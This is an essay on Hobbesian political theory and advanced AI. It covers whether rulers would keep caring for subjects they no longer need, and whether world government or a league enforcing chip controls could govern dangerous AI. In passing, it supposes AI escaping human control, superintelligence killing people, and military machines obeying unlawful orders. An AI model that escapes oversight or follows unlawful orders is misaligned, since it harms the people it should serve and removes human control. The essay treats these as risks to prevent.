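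Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers provide welfare mainly because they fear rebellion. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a Marxist-led rebellion, and he used oil money to win people over. In a wider statistical comparison, they found that rebels who threatened to take over the central government led oil-rich states to provide more welfare, but had no similar effect in states without oil. Oman is a serious objection to the simplest version of the intelligence curse, because Omanis did well under a ruler who hardly needed their taxes. But they did well because they could threaten him, and AI might take that power away too.

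Norway is the happiest case. Its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote, and the whole population benefits from it, but Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 paper by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. So existing institutions may protect people in democracies with AI, but this is little comfort to people who live under autocrats.

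### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

Mass armies are a better test of the claim that rulers share more with people they need for war. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied how top inheritance tax rates changed from 1816 to 2000, comparing countries that mobilised large armies or widened the vote with countries that didn't. They found that mass mobilisation raised taxes on large inheritances considerably, but found little evidence that widening the vote did. They argue that once a government had conscripted poor men to fight, people thought it fair to conscript rich men's wealth. Income taxes show a similar pattern, with the top American rate rising from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918.

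The evidence that mass armies brought people the vote is weaker. Britain's electorate rose from about 8 million to 21 million in 1918, after years of conscription. But Sweden and the Netherlands, which stayed neutral, also widened the vote between 1917 and 1921. Prussia had conscripted its young men for a century while giving the rich far more voting power than the poor. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen examined European voting reforms between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in nearby countries to measure the threat of revolution each government faced. They found strong evidence that this threat led to reform, and some evidence that war did.

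Armies also grew and shrank with technology, as Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage showed in 2014 with data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways made it possible to move and feed enormous armies in the nineteenth century, and accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. Top tax rates have fallen far since the mass armies disappeared, which fits the theory, but most people in the same countries kept the vote and public pensions. Rulers seem to find it harder to take away what people have than to refuse it in the first place, but they have never tried to take it away with police and soldiers who cannot refuse an order.

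### Duty, elections and revolt

Hobbes relied on duty as well as self-interest. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he says that the law of nature obliges a sovereign to secure the safety of the people. The sovereign would still have this duty if his subjects were useless to him. Hobbes also says that the law should provide for people who can't support themselves because of an unavoidable accident, rather than leave them to private charity. Workers whom AI had made unemployable would seem to qualify, although Hobbes was thinking of people unable to work and wanted to force everyone with a strong body to work.

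But a sovereign answers for this duty to God "and to none but Him". Hobbes could accept this because he thought that fulfilling the duty was also in the sovereign's interest. In the same chapter, he says that the good of the sovereign and the good of the people cannot be separated, since "it is a weak sovereign that has weak subjects". If AI separated the two, a ruler who abandoned his people would still violate his duty under Hobbes's theory, but they would have no lawful way to stop him.

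Subjects might rebel even if their rulers no longer need their work. Evrigenis points to chapter 31, where Hobbes describes rebellion as the natural punishment for negligent government, much as disease is for intemperance. Hobbes does not approve of rebellion, but a prudent ruler would fear it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let a government find and stop unrest before it spreads. That would remove rulers' fear of rebellion, which seems to have helped the people of Oman and brought the vote to many Europeans.

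Elections are a better protection. Most pensioners have stopped working, and their governments gain little financially by keeping them alive, yet rich democracies on average spend more on public pensions than on schools. Drago and Laine's first reason for powerful organisations to care about people hardly applies to pensioners, but the second does, because pensioners vote in large numbers. They also have children who work, and they paid taxes, so younger voters may feel that they have earned their pensions. People who had never had a job might get less sympathy, but they would not need it if they were the majority and governments kept holding elections and obeying the results.

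This last condition is the weak point, because it relies on officials and soldiers who can refuse to obey a president who has lost. If machines did their jobs, the outcome might depend on whose instructions they followed. A legislature could try to settle this in advance, for example by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders and preventing any one person from changing its instructions. People would have to insist on such rules while the government still needed their work.

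### Whether human work will stay valuable

Everything above assumes that AI can replace most workers. A common objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. In the same way, people might still find work as long as there aren't enough machines to do everything.

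The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still work, but their work was seldom worth the cost of feeding them. If a machine could do a person's job for a dollar a day, few employers would pay the person much more than that.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled how AI might change wages. In their model, if AI eventually takes over every task, wages rise for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. In another scenario, which Drago and Laine also mention, a small share of tasks always needs people, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence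 by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

So far there is only limited evidence that AI is taking people's jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. In their update, *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they put employment in this group 19 percent below that of its peers. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that junior staff would suffer first. But the 2025 study found that employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Other causes might also explain part of the gap among the young. For instance, technology companies hired unusually many people during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose.

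Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even less in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Many workers used chatbots, but their pay and hours had hardly changed. The records ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work, so the result may not apply to the systems companies use now.

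Even a large fall in young people's employment would not show that rulers had stopped needing their subjects. A 25-year-old who can't find work as a programmer may take another job and pay taxes on those wages. Income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly on their earnings, still brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue in 2024, so the government has a strong reason not to neglect its workers.

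Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares, and spending on schools and health then fell in countries that could easily afford it, that would be substantial evidence for the theory.

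Armies are also worth watching for signs that rulers need their subjects less. In 2024 Ukraine made more than a million drones but still had to lower its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers.

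## Whether the argument then calls for a world government

A world government would do little for people whose ruler had stopped needing them. Fear of foreign armies has given rulers a reason to keep their subjects healthy and productive, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear.

But the industry clause could also fail because competition between states had become decisive, too fast to answer, or fatal to everyone. The danger would then come from the lack of a common power over states. Hobbes thought individuals in that position should set one up, because covenants without the sword "are but words" and would not protect them. If AI made states as vulnerable to each other as ungoverned individuals are, his reasoning seems to require states to submit to a sovereign too.

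### Why Hobbes proposed no world sovereign

Hobbes never concluded that his argument called for a world government. Bull points out that the only universal kingdom Hobbes mentions is the kingdom of God, and that Hobbes fiercely rejected the Pope's claim to authority over Christian rulers. Bull thinks the idea of an agreement among sovereigns didn't occur to Hobbes.

Hobbes's remark that kings uphold the industry of their subjects is the simplest explanation of why his argument doesn't call for a world government. People under rival kings already have someone to protect their work, so they have less to gain from a new sovereign than ungoverned individuals do.

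Bull adds that individuals form states partly to be strong enough to resist outsiders, and mankind as a whole has no outsiders. An AI that had escaped human control might give governments a common enemy, but it could unite them only if they noticed it while they could still fight it and none of them accepted its help against the others.

Grewal argues, more ambitiously, that Hobbes saw no need for a world sovereign because good government at home would also bring peace abroad. On this reading, the remedy for disorder among states was "not analogous but identical" to the remedy for disorder within them.

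On this reading, people in the natural condition fight mainly out of fear. Each has to judge for himself who is a threat, and they judge differently, so some strike first. When people agree as equals to create what Hobbes calls a well-ordered commonwealth, they leave this judgement to the sovereign. Grewal argues that this also changes their passions, and that a state made up of such people has little use for aggressive war. A world of such states would be peaceful without a world government. This puts Hobbes close to Immanuel Kant, who in 1795 expected lasting peace from a federation of republics.

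Bull finds no sign that Hobbes thought a state's kind of government affected how it behaved abroad. Hobbes's text gives some support to both Bull and Grewal. Hobbes calls the appetite for conquest a disease of commonwealths, which implies that healthy ones don't have it. But he also tells rulers to weaken any foreigners they suspect, without exempting well-ordered commonwealths. Grewal accepts that he has to infer much of the theory because Hobbes seldom states it.

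History since then supports the idea more than Hobbes does. Established democracies have very rarely gone to war with each other, though they have often fought other states. But a state's good intentions reassure its neighbours only if those neighbours can see them. Two well-ordered states might still race to build superintelligence if neither could tell what the other was doing. Good order at home could also break down if AI meant that rulers no longer needed their subjects.

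### The argument from nuclear weapons

Many people thought the atomic bomb had already made a world government necessary. *Stillborn Leviathan* (2026), a conference paper, describes the surge of support after the first bombings, when the slogan was "one world or none". Emery Reves, a leading campaigner, argued in 1945 that sovereign states in contact with each other would inevitably fight.

Gregory Kavka called the reasoning behind such proposals the Nuclear World Government Argument. In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government*, he describes it as an international version of Hobbes's case for government, which holds that people need a sovereign to be safe from each other and to prosper by cooperating. Writers have put the argument in different ways, but it depends on something like the following premises.

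1. Nuclear-armed states with no common power over them are in a condition of war.
2. If this continues, it will probably lead to a war that kills most of their people.
3. Nothing less than a world government can make this danger acceptably small.
4. A world government would be less dangerous than the anarchy it replaced.
5. States can set one up without starting the war they want to prevent.

Premise 1 follows from Hobbes's definition of war, and premise 2 depends on an unknown yearly risk. Critics mostly attack the other three premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sorts their objections into claims that a world government is unnecessary, undesirable or infeasible.

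Kavka himself rejected world government as an alternative to nuclear deterrence. He thought the nuclear powers could realistically disarm together in the long run, and if he was right, premise 3 is false. The record since 1987 supports him only partly. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 without any world government. But South Africa, which had six bombs, is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

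Putting AI in place of nuclear weapons strengthens some of the premises and weakens others.

| Premise | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States are in a condition of war | None | This follows from the definition |
| 2. It will probably kill most people | Stronger, if superintelligence is near | States could lose control of AI without fighting a war |
| 3. Only a world government would help | Mixed | Deterrence works less well, but governments may be able to control the chips |
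| 4. A world government would be less dangerous | Weaker | Its subjects might be unable to resist it |
| 5. States can set one up safely | Weaker | They may have less time, and the leading state may expect to win |

AI's effect on premise 3 is the hardest to judge. Threats of retaliation can't deter an AI that has no cities to lose, and mutual sabotage may provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. But training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to hide than a nuclear warhead. A treaty on AI might therefore be easier to check than complete nuclear disarmament, at least until better methods make large data centres unnecessary.

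### The case for a single authority

Hans Morgenthau helped found modern realism, the school of thought that treats world politics as a struggle for power among states. Even he came to support a world state because of the danger of nuclear war. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), he and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr had concluded by about 1960 that a world state was logically necessary, but neither could explain how to create one. They had therefore not found a way to satisfy premise 5.

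Grewal considers Morgenthau's change of mind a natural result of misreading Hobbes, because someone who thinks states are just like ungoverned individuals will eventually conclude that states need a common government too. But Morgenthau could have been wrong about Hobbes and right about nuclear weapons, since whether states need a common government depends on how vulnerable they are now, not on what Hobbes believed in 1651.

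Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, admits that his argument is "no longer Hobbes' own". He starts from Hobbes's belief that government is valuable for what it does for individuals. On this view, states have no value of their own, so if a world government would protect people better, they have no Hobbesian reason to insist on borders.

Sætra also replies to the objection that states, being groups, are too unlike Hobbes's individuals. The natural condition already contains groups, such as the men who join forces to seize a farm. People there can cooperate but can't rely on each other to keep doing so, and the same is true of states and their alliances.

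Sætra uses two examples from 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the failure to limit climate change. The invasion is the weaker example, because Western governments kept their armies out largely because Russia has nuclear weapons, and a world government would have had the same problem with a rebellious province that had them. On climate change, Sætra cites the United Nations climate panel's finding that the necessary measures were technically and economically possible, and he blames politics for the failure to take them. AI could present a similar problem if every government preferred to develop it slowly but none wanted to do so alone.

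Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he says it could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, but it would have to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would happen if some invention made it easy to destroy civilisation. He concludes that general protection against such inventions would require both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. He doesn't claim that this settles whether people should want either.

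For AI, the case rests mainly on the number of projects. In the earlier example of ten projects, a world government that allowed only one would cut the risk that any project wrongly judges a dangerous system to be safe from about 40 percent to 5 percent. With no rival to beat, it could also wait as long as researchers needed, which no treaty could guarantee. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* makes a similar point about global problems in general. Supporters of world government think nothing else can solve these problems, though they don't expect it to solve them easily.

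### A sovereign nobody could resist or leave

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes responds to people who fear an all-powerful ruler. He says that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst any government does to people in general is "scarce sensible" compared with the miseries of civil war and of life without a master. If that were true of every government, including a world government, a Hobbesian would accept even a harsh world government to escape a fatal war.

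John Locke ridiculed this reasoning in 1689. He compared men who set up an absolute ruler to escape each other to men who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Hobbes could reply that an absolute ruler needs his subjects, because a king is weak if his people are. This is Hobbes's best defence of absolute rule, but it fails if the ruler gets his strength from machines, so it depends on one of the conditions that AI threatens.

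People under a bad world government would also have nowhere to go. Some of Hobbes's critics think he should have raised this objection himself. Grewal cites Nancy Stanlick, who argued in 2006 that a world sovereign would undermine the preservation of life, the principle on which Hobbes's theory rests. Her claim is too strong in general, because a decent world government might save far more lives than it endangered. But it is right about the worst case, since one murderous ruler could reach everyone.

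Bertrand Russell's views show how much the case for a world government depends on what would replace anarchy. *Russell’s View of Life Without World Government* describes him as preferring to err on the side of anarchy in domestic politics but not between states. He thought only a world government with a monopoly on the more serious weapons could make peace between states secure. He didn't consider this utopian, since national governments would have seemed just as fantastic in the Middle Ages. But he was writing in the 1950s, when a government with all the bombs would still have needed millions of people to obey it.

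Supporters of a world government could try to limit its powers with a constitution. Hobbes thought this was impossible, because he believed that anyone who could judge and punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign. The United States is strong evidence against him, since its president, Congress, courts and states have checked each other for more than two centuries, with one civil war. A world federation might limit power in the same way, but only if its officials and soldiers could still refuse unlawful orders, or if the machines that replaced them were designed to refuse such orders.

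### Civil war and the danger of getting there

A world government would end war between states by definition, but civil war, which Hobbes thought was the worst kind, would still be possible. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 took place inside a single empire, China, and killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people, more than the First World War.

Luis Cabrera, who has written widely in favour of global government, takes this danger seriously. Pavković (2015), commenting on Cabrera's *On World Government*, quotes his warning that the cure may be "worse than the disease". If countries merged quickly to escape nuclear war, many groups might then fight to leave.

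Rebels without advanced weapons would have little chance against a government that had them all, which might discourage rebellion. But civil wars often begin when part of the army changes sides, and it may take its weapons with it. The most relevant precedent is the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, when thousands of nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. All of them had gone to Russia by the end of 1996. Nobody fought over them, but the Soviet leadership had given up power without a civil war, and another government might not.

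Trying to create a world government could be more dangerous than having one. Hobbes's individuals have to agree at some calm moment to obey one person or assembly. Grewal notes that Hobbes never explains why people living in such fear would share these calm moments or act on them. Agreeing would be even harder for states, because the strongest one has the most to lose by submitting and might think it could soon rule the others instead.

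Governments came closest to trying this with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The plan failed because neither side wanted to be without bombs while it waited for the other to keep its word.

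The case for a world government depends heavily on the risk of leaving things as they are, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose anarchy among states with advanced AI has a 0.5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills most people. Suppose also that creating a world government has a 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe immediately, but lowers the yearly chance afterwards to 0.1 percent. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe.

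| Years | Anarchy | World government |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 12% |
| 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 100 | 39% | 19% |

The world government is the more dangerous choice for the first 26 years and the safer one after that. If the yearly risk under anarchy were 5 percent, the world government would be safer after about two years. So people may disagree about world government only because they disagree about how soon AI is likely to kill them.

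These figures leave out the risk of tyranny. Over a century, the world government in the first example lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. If it also had a 40 percent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny, it would be worth having only if that tyranny were less than about half as bad as the catastrophe. Hobbes would probably have thought the tyranny was less than half as bad, but many people who have lived under a totalitarian government would disagree.

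### An authority over dangerous AI alone

People would have less to fear from an authority that controlled only the most dangerous AI than from a world government, and states would give up less because they could keep their armies, taxes and courts. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development around the world. They hope this will lead to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until researchers can justify confidence that resuming is safe, which might take decades.

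Enforcement would rely heavily on controlling chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so governments could track where they go and inspect the data centres that use them. Barnett and Scher call for the power to monitor AI projects, evaluate them and, if necessary, enforce restrictions. But their paper is a research agenda, and its about 400 open questions include how governments could use chip controls to maintain a long moratorium and which computers they would have to monitor.

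They rate the risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI as low under a Halt, and lower overall than under the other three scenarios they compare. But they give a medium rating to the risk of locking in something harmful, such as a stable global tyranny, the same rating as if governments left AI mostly to private companies. Although these ratings are their own judgements about a scenario they favour, the medium rating is reasonable, because as chips and training methods improved, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and eventually perhaps the researchers themselves.

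Hobbes would probably not have considered this authority a common power. He says that people create one by giving a man or an assembly "all their power and strength". In chapter 18 he argues that a sovereign's main powers can't be separated, because a ruler who gives away control of the army can't enforce the courts' judgments. An authority with inspectors but no army could shut down a data centre in a weak country if powerful members supported it. If China or the United States refused to let inspectors in, only another great power could force it to, and trying to could start a war.

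The International Atomic Energy Agency has this weakness. Its inspectors can report a violation, and its board can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where five nuclear powers have a veto. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions. But most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so, and inspections have helped reassure their neighbours.

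Hobbes calls an agreement like this a league. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, he says a league with no power to enforce it is valid only until someone has just cause for distrust. He still calls leagues between commonwealths lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

How long a league on AI lasted would depend on what its members feared. A government that thought superintelligence would probably escape its control would have little reason to cheat, since the superintelligence could kill that government's own people. But if a government thought it could control superintelligence, it would be more tempted to cheat when the other members complied well, because even a small secret project might then put it far ahead.

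The members could give the league enough force to stop a great power. It would then be a common power in Hobbes's sense, but an authority that could defeat the Chinese or American army in a dispute over a data centre could also defeat it in any other dispute. The members would have created a world government, with most of its dangers.

A league weaker than a world government would leave states armed and suspicious of each other, as Hobbes described them. But if it stopped anyone from building superintelligence, it could preserve the conditions that made their hostility bearable. States could accept this limited protection if they discovered cheating early enough to survive it. Individuals in the state of nature would need more, because a single broken promise might kill them.
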